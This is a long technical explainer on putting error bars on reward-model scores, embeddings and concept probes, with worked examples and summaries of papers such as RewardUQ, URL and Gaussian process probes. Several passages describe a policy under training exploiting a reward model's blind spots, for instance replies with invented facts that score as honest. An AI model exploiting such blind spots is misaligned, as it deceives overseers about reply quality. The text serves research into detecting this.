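With a linear head, there is no need to train a sample of heads, because one can calculate approximately which weights are plausible. The method begins with a prior for the weights, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, where λ is called the prior precision. The comparisons turn it into a posterior, which has no simple formula. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature at the peak. Where the curvature is sharp, a small change in the weights would fit the comparisons much worse,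 so the distribution is narrow. The result is:

H = λI + Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected replies in a comparison, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. H records how much evidence there is in each direction of the embedding space. The factor w equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the choice, so comparisons with uncertain outcomes count for more. *RewardUQ* sets w to 1 for every comparison. Otherwise, each change in the head's weights would change w and require a new calculation of the whole sum.

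Take an embedding with two numbers, a prior precision of 1, and 99 comparisons whose embeddings differ by one unit along the first axis and not at all along the second. Each comparison adds 1 to the first entry of H, so:

H = diag(100, 1)

For a reply with the embedding (1, 0), u = √(1/100) = 0.1. For a reply with the embedding (0, 1), u = √(1/1) = 1. Three comparisons along the untried axis would halve the uncertainty there, but halving it along the tried axis would take another 300.

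Setting w to 1 makes the 0.1 too small, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. If p were 0.5 for all 99 choices, the first entry of H would be 25.75 instead of 100, and u would be about 0.2. The multiplier β also varies between methods. *RewardUQ* uses 0.5 for this head and 2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout. Treating u as a relative measure is therefore safer until someone has checked the intervals against new comparisons.

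Something like the centring problem occurs here too. Suppose every reply has a 1 on the second axis, perhaps because that axis represents a feature common to all fluent text. Replies at (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, 1) then each have an uncertainty of about 1. But the difference between their embeddings is (1, 0), so the difference between their scores has an uncertainty of only 0.1. To measure how well the model can rank two replies, one should put the difference between their embeddings into the formula.

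The method requires little extra computation. According to Hahami and colleagues, computing a score and its variance takes one pass through the language model and one multiplication by a d × d matrix, where d is the length of the embedding. For an embedding of 4,000 numbers, the matrix step takes about 16 million multiplications, while the pass takes billions. The formula also avoids the sampling error of a small ensemble.

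But the method assumes that the score is a linear function of the embedding. Along the tried axis, a reply at (10, 0) gets an uncertainty of 1, ten times that of the reply at (1, 0). This uncertainty is reasonable if the same trend continues, but too low if the trend reverses, as it might for very long answers.

The method also assumes that the embedding is exact. Suppose the first axis tracks how candid a reply sounds, and a new reply sounds candid but includes an invented fact. If the language model doesn't detect the invention, the new reply may have the same embedding as familiar candid replies, (1, 0), and therefore the same uncertainty, 0.1. Further comparisons of ordinary candid replies will lower that uncertainty, even though they provide no evidence about how people judge invented facts.

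### Heads that output a spread

All of these methods estimate how much the score would change if the model's weights or activations changed. Another approach is to train a network to output the spread of the score directly.

A mean-variance head outputs a mean r and a variance s² for each reply. It treats the reward as a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and the Bradley-Terry formula then applies to the drawn rewards. To a good approximation, the predicted probability is:

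p(A preferred to B) ≈ sigmoid( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(1 + 0.39 (s²(A) + s²(B))) )

Larger variances move the prediction towards 0.5. Training adjusts the means and variances together to fit people's choices, and it takes little more compute than training an ordinary reward model.

A single comparison can't separate the effect of the mean from that of the variance. A gap of 0.8 with no variance gives a probability of 0.69, and so does a gap of 1.28 when each reply has a variance of 2. Training can separate these cases only under the assumption that a reply has the same mean and variance in every comparison, and that similar replies have similar means and variances. Even when this works, s² describes noise or disagreement in the judgements people have already made. For a kind of reply that nobody has judged, the network extrapolates s² from other replies, just as it extrapolates the score.

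*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a quantile head, which doesn't assume a normal distribution. The head outputs a series of values that divide the likely ratings into bands of equal probability, and the median serves as the score. It is trained on numerical ratings, such as scores for helpfulness, instead of comparisons. The rating scale fixes the zero point, so the scores don't need centring.

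It learns these values by minimizing the pinball loss, which penalizes guesses that are too low differently from guesses that are too high. For the 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 for a guess one point too low and 0.1 for a guess one point too high. The total loss is lowest when 90% of ratings fall below the guess.

Pan and colleagues then adjust the intervals with conformal prediction. They set aside 20% of the training data as a calibration set. For each reply in this set, they find the smallest number of neighbouring bands needed to include its actual rating, always taking the bands that form the narrowest interval. They sort these numbers from smallest to largest and, for a target of 90%, choose the one about nine-tenths of the way up the list, which would be the 900th if there were 999 calibration replies. Each new reply gets an interval made of that many bands.

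These intervals will include the actual rating at least 90% of the time, even if the quantiles are inaccurate. The guarantee requires the new replies and the calibration replies to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A policy in training breaks this condition because it produces replies unlike those in the calibration set. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shifts of this kind may make the intervals less reliable. The guarantee is also an average over all replies, so intervals too wide for ordinary replies can make up for intervals too narrow for strange ones. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger result for individual replies, but it holds only in the limit of a very large calibration set and if the quantiles become accurate.

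A wide interval may only mean that raters disagree, although Pan and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the reward model is confused. If disagreement is the cause, the interval is correct and more ratings won't narrow it. The pinball loss also doesn't ensure a wide interval for a reply unlike any that people have rated.

### The limit on learning uncertainty from outcomes

Training the head to output its epistemic uncertainty directly might seem to fix this. For ordinary probabilities, there are suitable losses called proper scoring rules, which are lowest on average when the prediction equals the true probability. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) explains that the average loss has an irreducible part, which reflects aleatoric uncertainty, and a part due to imperfect knowledge. If 69% of people prefer reply A and the model predicts 50%, the average logarithmic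 loss is 0.69. Of this, 0.62 would remain even with a perfect prediction, and the other 0.07 comes from not knowing the true figure.

A second-order prediction is a probability distribution over that true figure. It might put nearly all its weight close to 0.69, or spread it evenly from 0 to 1. The distribution's width represents epistemic uncertainty. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined a common way to train such predictions by averaging an ordinary loss over the predicted distribution.

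Suppose a coin has landed heads in 7 of 10 tosses. One prediction gives equal weight to a 50% and a 90% chance of heads, while another puts all its weight on 70%. If the next toss is heads, the average logarithmic loss is 0.40 for the first prediction and 0.36 for the second. If it is tails, the losses are 1.50 and 1.20. The second prediction has the lower loss either way, although ten tosses are too few to justify its certainty about the chance of heads. Bengs and colleagues proved that minimising this loss leads to complete certainty, whatever the number of tosses.

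Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from an even spread. Bengs and colleagues simulated this with a fair coin and several penalty strengths, measuring the reported uncertainty on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (an even spread). With a strength of 0.00001, the uncertainty was 0 after only 10 tosses. It was 4.87 both with a strength of 0.1 after 1,000 tosses and with a strength of 10 after 100,000 tosses, so a penalty 100 times stronger needed 100 times as much data to reach the same uncertainty.

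Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) concluded in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that no other loss seems to avoid the problem. To see why, suppose Ann knows a coin is fair, while Ben considers every bias equally likely. Both expect heads with probability 0.5, so if a loss depends only on the prediction and the result of one toss, any given prediction has the same expected loss for both. The same predictions are therefore best for both, and the loss can't make certainty that the coin is fair the single best answer for Ann and an even spread over all biases the single best answer for Ben.

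Bengs and colleagues say the technical conditions of the theorems in the 2023 paper don't cover every possible loss. The theorems as worded also seem too strong, since they rule out even losses that never penalise honesty but don't reward it either. For example, the squared error of the average forecast appears to meet the conditions of the theorem for categories, yet an honest prediction always minimises it. Every other prediction with the same average also minimises it, so it gives no reason to prefer the honest one. The argument about Ann and Ben doesn't depend on any of these conditions.

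Mean-variance heads face the same obstacle if developers interpret s² as epistemic uncertainty. Each labeller's choice is like one toss, and training can fit only the averaged probability, such as the 0.69 that two different combinations of gap and variance produced. The theorem doesn't apply to quantile heads because they predict the spread of ratings, which can be estimated from the data, but that spread doesn't measure how little the model knows about a reply. Hahami and colleagues recommend keeping labellers' stated confidence, since the usual loss treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label. That should help the model estimate the probability of a choice, but it doesn't show how much the model knows about that probability.

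The limit applies to losses that score one outcome at a time. For two tosses of the same coin, Ann gives two heads a probability of 1/4, while Ben gives it 1/3, because he would take the first head as evidence that the coin is biased towards heads. In principle, a reward model with an output that predicts two labellers' joint judgements of the same pair of replies could therefore learn something about its epistemic uncertainty. This would require at least two labels per pair, and what the model learned might not generalise to unusual replies.

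Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty requires a prior. Ensembles and the Bayesian last layer also need one, though the last layer makes it explicit. In the two-axis example, raising the prior precision from 1 to 4 barely changes the uncertainty along the tried axis, from 0.100 to 0.099, but halves it along the untried axis, from 1 to 0.5, without any new evidence. The error bars depend most on the developer's assumptions where there are no comparisons, which is also where a policy is most likely to find overrated replies.

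### Choosing by budget and access

A developer who can see only the scores of someone else's reward model has few options. She can collect human ratings for a sample of replies, measure how far the scores are from those ratings, and use the size of the differences as a margin of error. The margin can affect which reply she picks only if it differs between kinds of reply.

If she can also read the embeddings, the Bayesian last layer is a sensible place to start because it adds so little computation. An ensemble of small heads takes more training but doesn't assume that the score is linear. *RewardUQ* found that both methods did much better with language models already fine-tuned on about 26 million comparisons than with the general-purpose models used in most earlier work. No method was best in all its tests.

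When only a general-purpose model is available but the developer can train its weights, LoRA adapters and dropout with a fine-tuned policy are more attractive, since both can adapt the embeddings to the comparisons. LoRA needs several passes through the model for every reply, which may be practical for choosing among a few candidates but not for scoring every reply in a long training run. Dropout takes less compute to run, but its error bars need more checking because they depend on the dropout rate.

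A quantile head makes sense when there are numerical ratings and the aim is to find replies that raters disagree about. In an ensemble of quantile heads, the width of the intervals could measure this disagreement, while the differences between the heads could separately measure uncertainty due to limited data.

A full ensemble is worth the extra compute mainly if its members start from different pretrained models. Training copies of one pretrained model with different seeds takes almost as much compute, and the copies may all miss the same distinctions between replies. Different pretrained models already have different embeddings, so the differences between their scores can reflect some of the uncertainty about those embeddings.

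## Estimating the uncertainty of the embedding underneath the score

Most methods for putting error bars on a score treat the embedding as exact. A separate field, which Steiner had neglected, according to his correction, estimates the uncertainty of the embedding itself. Much of this work comes from computer vision and is tested on penguins and car models, so its methods need some adaptation before they can be applied to human values.

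### Why the score can't repair the embedding

Information theory sets a limit on the chain from text to embedding to score, known as the data-processing inequality:

I(value; score) ≤ I(value; embedding) ≤ I(value; text)

Here *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Each step can lose information about how good a reply is, but can't add any. *URL* (Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for uncertainty in image models, uses this inequality to argue that the embedding is a bottleneck for every task that relies on it.

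Suppose a language model gives the same embedding to honest replies, worth 1, and to replies with an invented fact, worth −1. Any head then gives both kinds the same score. If raters check 10,000 such replies and find that 95% are honest, the best single score is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, with a standard error of about 0.004. That score is 1.9 too high for every reply with an invented fact. If the policy later learns to invent a fact in 60% of its replies, their average value falls to −0.2, but the score and its standard error stay the same.

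A head that also predicts the spread of ratings would do somewhat better, because it would predict a standard deviation of about 0.44. But the head would treat this spread as noise, since more ratings of the same replies wouldn't reduce it. For the system as a whole, the uncertainty is epistemic, because a better embedding would remove it.

The limit applies to any method that uses only the embedding. Developers who also train the language model's weights work from the text again, so they can restore a lost distinction if the comparisons depend on it. Kirchhof and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that a wrong embedding makes the prediction wrong in any later task, because how good an embedding is depends on which distinctions the task needs. An embedding that confuses two species of gull can still show that the picture contains a bird, and one that doesn't capture whether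 a claim is true may still support accurate scores for tone.

### Feature collapse

Researchers use the term feature collapse when unlike inputs receive nearly identical embeddings. It can happen because training rewards a network only for distinctions that affect its training task. Suppose each input has two features, and the network computes a one-number embedding by multiplying the first feature by 1 and the second by 0.001, because the second hardly mattered in training. The embeddings of three inputs are then:

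| Input | Embedding |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| (2, 0) | 2.00 |
| (1, 50) | 1.05 |

The third input might be unlike anything in the training data, but its embedding is twenty times closer to the first input's than the second input's is. An error bar that depends on distance from familiar embeddings would therefore be narrow for the third input. In a reward model, the neglected feature might be whether a claim is true, if labellers rarely checked this.

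Feature collapse differs from representational collapse, which Gögl and Yau (2026) discuss in *Var-JEPA*. Representational collapse affects networks that learn by predicting one embedding from another, because such a network can make its predictions perfect by giving every input the same embedding. In one of their tests, a classifier that used the embeddings of a standard model of this type recognised only 11% of handwritten digits, about the rate of random guessing. Feature collapse is harder to notice than a failure of that size because performance on ordinary data may remain excellent.

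### Embeddings with a learned spread

*Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (Kirchhof, 2024) illustrates the problem with two photographs. One clearly shows a penguin, while the other could show a penguin, a seal or perhaps a beaver. An ordinary network assigns each photograph an exact point and passes on no indication that the second point is a guess. Text can be ambiguous in the same way. If a friend says of a novel, "I've never read anything like it", he may be praising the book or avoiding giving an opinion.

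In a probabilistic embedding, the network outputs the centre and spread of a distribution instead of a single point. The training data has no labels for the spread, so the network has to learn it from the training task. One method, MCInfoNCE, takes two random crops of each image and draws 16 samples from each crop's distribution. The loss is low when samples from the same image lie close to each other and far from samples of other images.

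A simplified example shows why an ambiguous image gets a wide distribution. Suppose the blurred animal is equally likely to match a penguin or a seal, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true match. If the network places the image among the penguins, with a probability of 0.99 for penguin and 0.01 for seal, the average loss is 2.31. If it spreads the samples evenly over both regions, the loss is 0.69. For the clear photograph, the narrow distribution has the lower loss, 0.01 against 0.69.

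With a linear head, the spread of the embedding carries over to the score. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the embedding and H⁻¹ that of the weights, the variance of the score is approximately:

u² = θᵀΣθ + zᵀH⁻¹z

The first term is new and comes from the uncertainty of the embedding. The second is the uncertainty of the Bayesian last layer. In the toy model, the weights for candour, flattery and length are 1.0, −0.5 and 0.8. Suppose an ambiguous reply has independent variances of 0.16 for candour and 0.09 for flattery, and its length is known exactly. The first term is then 0.16 + 0.25 × 0.09, or about 0.18. If the weights alone gave a standard deviation of 0.25, the total standard deviation would be about 0.50, so error bars that ignored the embedding would be half as wide as they should be.

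The calculation covers uncertainty about where a reply belongs among the features the embedding already has. If no direction in the embedding tracks whether a claim is true, the spread can't represent doubt about whether it is.

### Predicting the model's own loss

Another construction trains a small module to predict how large the main network's loss will be on a given input. In the version that Kirchhof and colleagues tested, the network minimises:

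L(x) + λ(κ(x) − L(x))²

L(x) is the ordinary loss, κ(x) is the module's prediction of it, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Training treats L(x) in that term as a fixed target. Otherwise, the network could reduce the term by changing L(x) to match κ(x).

The module learns to predict the average loss for similar embeddings. If two images have similar embeddings, and the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on one and 0.2 on the other, the losses are 0.11 and 1.61. The best prediction for both images is then about 0.86, the average of the two losses.

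For a reward model, the module would predict the loss on a comparison, including the irreducible part due to real disagreement. The prediction can help a developer decide how far to trust the model's guess about the next choice, but a high predicted loss doesn't mean that more data would help.

Kirchhof and colleagues attached both the loss module and the modules that estimate the spread of probabilistic embeddings to the embedding. If an honest reply and a dishonest one have the same embedding, these modules must assign them the same uncertainty. Training could make the embedding carry signs of ambiguity, but only of ambiguity that affects the training task.

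### Layers that preserve distance

Spectral-normalised neural Gaussian processes (SNGP) try to prevent feature collapse by limiting how much the network can distort distances. Many deep networks have layers that add a correction g(x) to their input x. Spectral normalisation limits the factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. If g can't stretch distances by more than a factor c, with c below 1, then:

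distance after the layer ≥ (1 − c) × distance before the layer

With c = 0.5, inputs that are 10 apart remain at least 5 apart after one layer. After ten such layers, the guaranteed distance is only about 0.01, so the guarantee is weak in a deep network unless c is small. But a small c restricts what each layer can learn.

The last layer of SNGP converts the embedding h(x) into features φ(x) = cos(Wh(x) + b), where W and b are random and fixed. The variance of the output is:

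φ(x)ᵀ (I + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(x)

Φ contains the features of all the training examples. The formula has the same form as the one for the Bayesian last layer, but here an input far from the training data tends to get a high variance even if it lies along a familiar direction, because its cosine features form an unfamiliar pattern.

Distance awareness seems better suited to detecting unusual inputs than to detecting small changes that matter. "The novel came out in 1987" and "The novel came out in 1978" are almost the same text, so a network that preserves distance may place them close together in the embedding, even if one is true and the other false.

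### The URL benchmark

By 2023, researchers had many ways to estimate an embedding's uncertainty, but they had mostly tested uncertainty estimates on the datasets they trained on. The Uncertainty-aware Representation Learning (URL) benchmark tested whether the estimates still worked on new data. Kirchhof and colleagues trained eleven methods on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Five used probabilistic embeddings, and the others were loss prediction, SNGP, dropout, an ensemble and two simple baselines. The main test used photographs of birds, cars and products from three other datasets, whose classes the networks hadn't trained on.

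For each photograph, the benchmark finds the nearest neighbour, which is the photograph with the most similar embedding, and checks whether both belong to the same class, such as the same species of bird. It then measures how often a photograph with a wrong neighbour has a higher uncertainty than one with a right neighbour. Suppose three photographs with right neighbours have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two with wrong neighbours have 0.4 and 0.9. The photograph with the wrong neighbour has the higher uncertainty in five of the six possible pairs, so the result is 0.83. Random uncertainties would give 0.5.

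The best methods, MCInfoNCE and loss prediction, averaged 0.569 and 0.568. An ordinary classifier trained on the target classes, with the spread of its class probabilities as the uncertainty, reached 0.68. The best methods therefore closed less than two-fifths of the gap between chance and this classifier. Even their scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose each method's settings using other classes from the same target datasets. The embeddings transferred much better. For one network design, the best pretrained version found a correct neighbour 48% of the time, compared with 54% after training on the target data.

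The ensemble transferred poorly, but its ten heads shared one network and therefore one embedding. Differences between their outputs can't measure uncertainty about that embedding, and the same limit applies to the low-compute ensembles of reward models. The result doesn't show how well an ensemble of separately trained networks would have transferred.

Most models scored above 0.7 on the ImageNet classes they had trained on, but those scores barely predicted their scores on new datasets (rank correlation 0.09). Whether a model became less certain when the researchers cropped an image was a better predictor of performance on new data (rank correlation 0.54). If reward models behave similarly, a developer who checks error bars only on familiar kinds of comparison will learn little about how reliable they are on unfamiliar ones.

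The benchmark also differs from a test for unfamiliar inputs. A method can detect that every bird photograph is unlike its training data and still fail to identify which birds it has confused. Probabilistic embeddings and loss prediction ranked errors within new data relatively well, but loss prediction and similar methods were worse at separating new data from old than simple measures such as the length of the embedding vector. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that their benchmark mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from sources such as blur or a hidden wing. A reward model under optimisation needs both to rank errors and to detect unfamiliar inputs, since the policy trained against it may produce replies that are ambiguous, unfamiliar or both.

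### Work since the benchmark

In *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (2024), Kirchhof later added lightweight uncertainty modules to large vision models. Practitioners can download these and use them on new datasets without further training. One figure plots the embeddings of photographs of six dog breeds, with larger, fainter dots for more uncertain photographs. The uncertain photographs tend to show too little of the dog.

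*Uncertainty-Driven Embedding Convolution* (Lim, Noh and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to text. It starts with an existing embedding model and applies the Laplace approximation to the weights of the model's last layer. If h is the list of numbers that enters that layer, each number in the embedding gets a variance of the form hᵀH⁻¹h. The paper then combines several models, weighting each in proportion to exp(−v/T), where v is the model's total variance for the text and T controls how strongly the variance affects the weight. With T = 0.1 and variances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the weights are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

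Lim and colleagues tested calibration on a yes-or-no task built from a dataset of search queries and passages. For three ordinary models, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was between 0.063 and 0.077. Adding the variance reduced it to between 0.036 and 0.043. This work is closer to a reward model than bird photographs are, because the method works on text and needs no retraining. But the method moves the problem down by only one layer. It treats h as exact, so it can't account for anything that the earlier layers have lost. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only epistemic uncertainty and may inherit biases from the underlying models.

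In *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026) train a network to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of an image. The hidden part next to a pavement and a parked car might contain a fire hydrant or a pedestrian, so the network draws many possible predictions and measures how much they vary. Across patches from many images, this variation had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the actual error. Within single images the average was only 0.16, so the method is a poor guide to where in an image the errors lie. It also measures uncertainty about hidden content, whereas a reward model is normally given the whole reply.

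Gögl and Yau embed each row of a data table as a distribution. When they discarded the most uncertain half of a census dataset, one classifier's accuracy on the rest rose from 85.2% to 92.1%. On a forest cover dataset, the same step sometimes made no difference or slightly lowered accuracy.

Their training also requires the network to reconstruct the row from its embedding, which discourages it from discarding information. In a simulation with two groups, removing this requirement reduced the accuracy of a simple classifier from 99% to 54%, barely above chance. A similar requirement might help a reward model's embedding keep details such as an invented date. But it would not give such details special priority, because a word's weight in reconstruction depends on how hard it is to predict, not on how much people care about it.

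### From image classes to values

The URL benchmark can mark a neighbour as right or wrong because each photograph has a class label. People disagree about the class of 29.9% of the images in ImageNet, according to a study that Kirchhof cites, but what a photograph shows does not depend on what the raters think. There is no agreed label for whether a reply is "good", and when people disagree about one, there may be no fact that would settle the matter.

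Kirchhof and colleagues partly addressed disagreement by using five more datasets in which several people had labelled each image. Models with higher benchmark scores also tended to be more uncertain about the images that people disagreed on, with a rank correlation of 0.80. They add that the benchmark isn't limited to images and can work without labels, for example by checking whether two crops of one image are neighbours. Two paraphrases of a reply could replace the crops. That would test whether the embedding preserves meaning, which is easier to check than whether it preserves what people value.

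A proposed version for reward models would use pairs of replies. Developers would sort their comparisons by the kind of preference, such as honesty, brevity or tact, and leave out one kind when training the reward model and its uncertainty module. For each held-out pair, they would subtract one reply's embedding from the other's, because a linear head's comparison depends only on this difference. They would store every pair in both orders so that the order doesn't reveal which reply was preferred.

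For each pair, they would then find the most similar difference among the other held-out pairs. The two replies about the novel differ by (0.6, −0.4, 0), and the labeller preferred the first. If the nearest difference from another pair is (0.5, −0.3, 0.1), and people preferred the first reply there too, that neighbour counts as right. As in the original benchmark, the result would be the probability that a pair with a wrong neighbour has higher uncertainty than a pair with a right one.

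A reward model trained on other examples of the held-out preference could be the upper reference. The Bayesian last layer would be a useful baseline, because an embedding method that can't beat it adds nothing to the easily computed error bars that developers already have. Developers should repeat the test with each kind of preference held out in turn, since honesty may transfer differently from tact.

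Fact-checkers should label the pairs about honesty, because if labellers miss the same invented facts that the embedding misses, the test will count some neighbours as right when they are wrong. Tact can't be fact-checked, so developers could instead collect many judgements of each pair and see whether the uncertainty is higher where people disagree. The language model will also have been trained on a lot of text about honesty and tact before developers train the reward model, so a good result wouldn't show that the method works for values missing from that earlier training.

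Developers should report the share of right neighbours alongside the main result. If only about half the neighbours are right, the embedding probably doesn't capture the held-out preference, and developers should improve the embedding before working on its error bars.

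## Estimating the uncertainty of a single concept inside a model

Developers who want a system to track honesty don't have to train a reward model. They can also look for the concept inside a language model that already exists. They collect replies that people have labelled honest or dishonest, run each one through the model, and record the numbers that one of its layers produces, known as activations. They then fit a probe, usually of this form:

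p(honest) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, and b is a constant. The weights define a direction, and a reply whose activations lie further along it gets a higher probability. The formula doesn't show how much w would change with other training examples, or where w stops tracking honesty.

### Comparing a concept across a dozen models

One way to measure the uncertainty of a direction is to compare it across models. Steiner suggested taking the "dog" directions from a dozen models, putting the vectors on a common scale, and calculating how much they vary. He hadn't seen anyone do this, and he listed it among the experiments he wanted the field to run.

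The calculation needs an extra step because separately trained networks don't share a coordinate system. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal numbers in a different order. If honesty corresponds to (1, 0) in one network and (0, 1) in the other, the two vectors look unrelated, even after rescaling, although honesty plays the same role in both networks.

Readings are easier to compare. Researchers could run the same replies through every model, rescale each probe's readings to have mean 0 and variance 1, and calculate the standard deviation across probes for each reply. For example, four probes might read 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2 on a plainly candid reply, a standard deviation of about 0.08. On a sarcastic compliment, the same probes might read −1.5, −0.1, 0.2 and 1.4, a standard deviation of about 1.19. The larger spread suggests that the models' representations of "honesty"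 differ when a reply is sarcastic.

The spread still leaves out the uncertainty within each model, as with the coin that lands heads 51% of the time. It also leaves out uncertainty about the training procedure and the probing method, which are held fixed. Varying the architecture, which Steiner recommended for ensembles in general, would capture some of that uncertainty.

### Features found without labels

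Some researchers look for features without choosing a concept first. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training loss has two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first part of the loss penalises differences between the activations x and their reconstruction x̂, and the second discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. Researchers then name each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

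The features in a dictionary depend on its size and on the random weights at the start of training, so a feature might appear in one run only by chance. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, used agreement between dictionaries to filter features. They fine-tuned small language models on feedback. For each of the layers that had changed most, they trained two autoencoders, one twice as large as the other, and had GPT-4 describe only the features that matched best across the pair. They took the idea from work by Sharkey and colleagues, who had found similar features in two autoencoders of different sizes.

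A close match between features from two autoencoders is very unlikely to be luck. In a layer with 4,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016, and the highest cosine among 8,000 random candidates would be only about 0.07. A pair with a cosine of 0.9 must therefore reflect something in the activations. Since autoencoders of different sizes can't start from the same weights, a match between them also means that both learned the feature despite starting from different random seeds.

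But picking the best matches doesn't show what share of features would fail to match. If a feature appears in only one dictionary, the cause could be the size or the seed. To separate the two, researchers would need to train several autoencoders of the same size on the same activations, change only the seed, and report the fraction of features that recur. Even a feature that recurs every time could be mislabeled, as when one that researchers call "honesty" responds to a formal tone instead.

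### How the choice of examples moves a concept vector

A concept activation vector is the direction that separates examples of a concept from random examples. Researchers might use 50 pictures of stripes and N random pictures to get a vector for "striped". Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much the vector changes when someone draws a different set of random examples. Write β_N for the vector from N random examples and β_∞ for the vector it approaches as N grows. Under some mild assumptions, they proved that for large N:

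√N (β_N − β_∞) is approximately normal with mean 0 and a fixed covariance

The variance of the vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so using four times as many examples roughly halves the standard deviation. Experiments on images, text, tables and multimodal data showed the same pattern.

The result is useful for deciding how many random examples to collect, but it concerns the distance from β_∞, which may itself be the wrong direction. Suppose a layer has one axis for honesty and one for length. Random replies average (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 on each axis. The developer's 50 honest replies happen to be short and average (1, −0.8). One simple method uses the difference between the two averages as the concept vector. On each axis, 100 random replies contribute 0.1 to the standard error, and 400 contribute 0.05. As more random replies are added,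 the vector converges to (1, −0.8), which is 39 degrees away from the honesty axis. A long, honest reply at (1, 2) then scores 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, while a short lie at (−1, −2) scores 0.6.

The theorem also treats the 50 concept examples as fixed. If honest replies vary as much as random ones, a fresh set of 50 would add a variance of 1/50 on each axis, and the total standard error with N random replies would be √(1/50 + 1/N). This is 0.173 for 100 random replies and 0.150 for 400, and it never falls below 0.141. After about the first hundred random replies, the developer would gain more from collecting more honest ones. Resampling both sets would give a fairer error bar than resampling the random set alone.

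Earlier studies that Wenkmann and Garreau cite suggest that systematic errors matter in practice. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that vectors for the same concept can have low cosine similarity if they come from different datasets. Nicolson and colleagues found that a concept's direction changes from layer to layer, mixes with related concepts, and can depend on where the concept appears in a picture.

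A precise vector can also lead to an unstable conclusion. Researchers often use concept vectors to calculate a TCAV score, the share of inputs in a class for which moving along the vector would strengthen the model's prediction of that class. Suppose the effect is clearly positive for 50% of inputs, clearly negative for 30%, and exactly zero at β_∞ for the other 20%. A tiny error in the vector can make the effect positive or negative for all of the last group, so one run can give a score of 0.7 and another 0.5, however large N is. Wenkmann and Garreau showed that, for this reason, the variance of the score may not shrink with N, although averaging over s separate runs reduces it in proportion to 1/s. Several smaller runs would therefore help more than one large run when the effect is close to zero for many inputs.

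### Gaussian process probes

The error bars so far describe the direction as a whole. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) introduces a probe that gives a separate uncertainty for each input by replacing the single classifier with a probability distribution over possible classifiers.

Before it is fitted to any labels, the probe has a Beta(ε, ε) prior over g, the probability that the concept applies to a given input. Beta distributions are a standard family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1. Every value of g is equally likely when ε = 1, while values near 0 and 1 are more likely when ε is below 1, which suits concepts that usually either clearly apply or clearly don't.

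If the concept applies to a labelled example, the distribution at that example becomes Beta(ε + s, ε), where s sets how much one label counts. If it doesn't apply, the distribution becomes Beta(ε, ε + s).

The probe extends this evidence to other inputs with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to get similar values. Wang and colleagues measured the similarity of two inputs by adding a 1 to the end of each input's list of activations and taking the cosine of the angle between the two lists. This is equivalent to putting a probability distribution over the weights of a linear probe, so the method is closely related to the Bayesian last layer. The posterior has an exact formula, and the probe needs only the model's activations, not its training data or gradients.

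For a new input, the method reports three numbers:

judged probability = the average of g

alea = the average of −g log g − (1 − g) log(1 − g)

episteme = −(entropy of the distribution of g)

Alea measures how fuzzy the label is and can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. Episteme measures how narrow the probe's distribution over g is, and is 0 if all values of g are equally likely.

If g is known to be 0.5, alea is 0.69. If g is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.99, the judged probability is still 0.5, but alea is only 0.06 because the input has a nearly definite answer that the probe hasn't learned yet.

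Wang and colleagues illustrated the difference with olives. In a 1978 study, about 60% of people said that an olive is a fruit. The concept of fruit has a fuzzy edge. Now suppose someone shows you an olive in a martini glass and calls it a "blicket". Is an olive on a tree a blicket too? You can't be sure, because you have seen only one. The probe gave these results:

| Concept | Judged probability | Episteme | Alea |
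|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 57% | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| Blicket | 91% | 0.49 | 0.22 |

The 57% is a well-supported estimate of a fuzzy concept, while the 91% is a guess based on very little evidence. A reader who saw only the probabilities would wrongly conclude that the second finding is safer.

The guess is also more confident than the 60% that Wang and colleagues imagined for a person. The prior can produce this confidence. With s = 1, a single positive example raises the judged probability at that point to 1.1/1.2, or 92%, if ε = 0.1, but to only 67% if ε = 1. A developer who chooses a small ε, and so assumes that replies are nearly always clearly honest or clearly dishonest, will get confident readings from very few labels.

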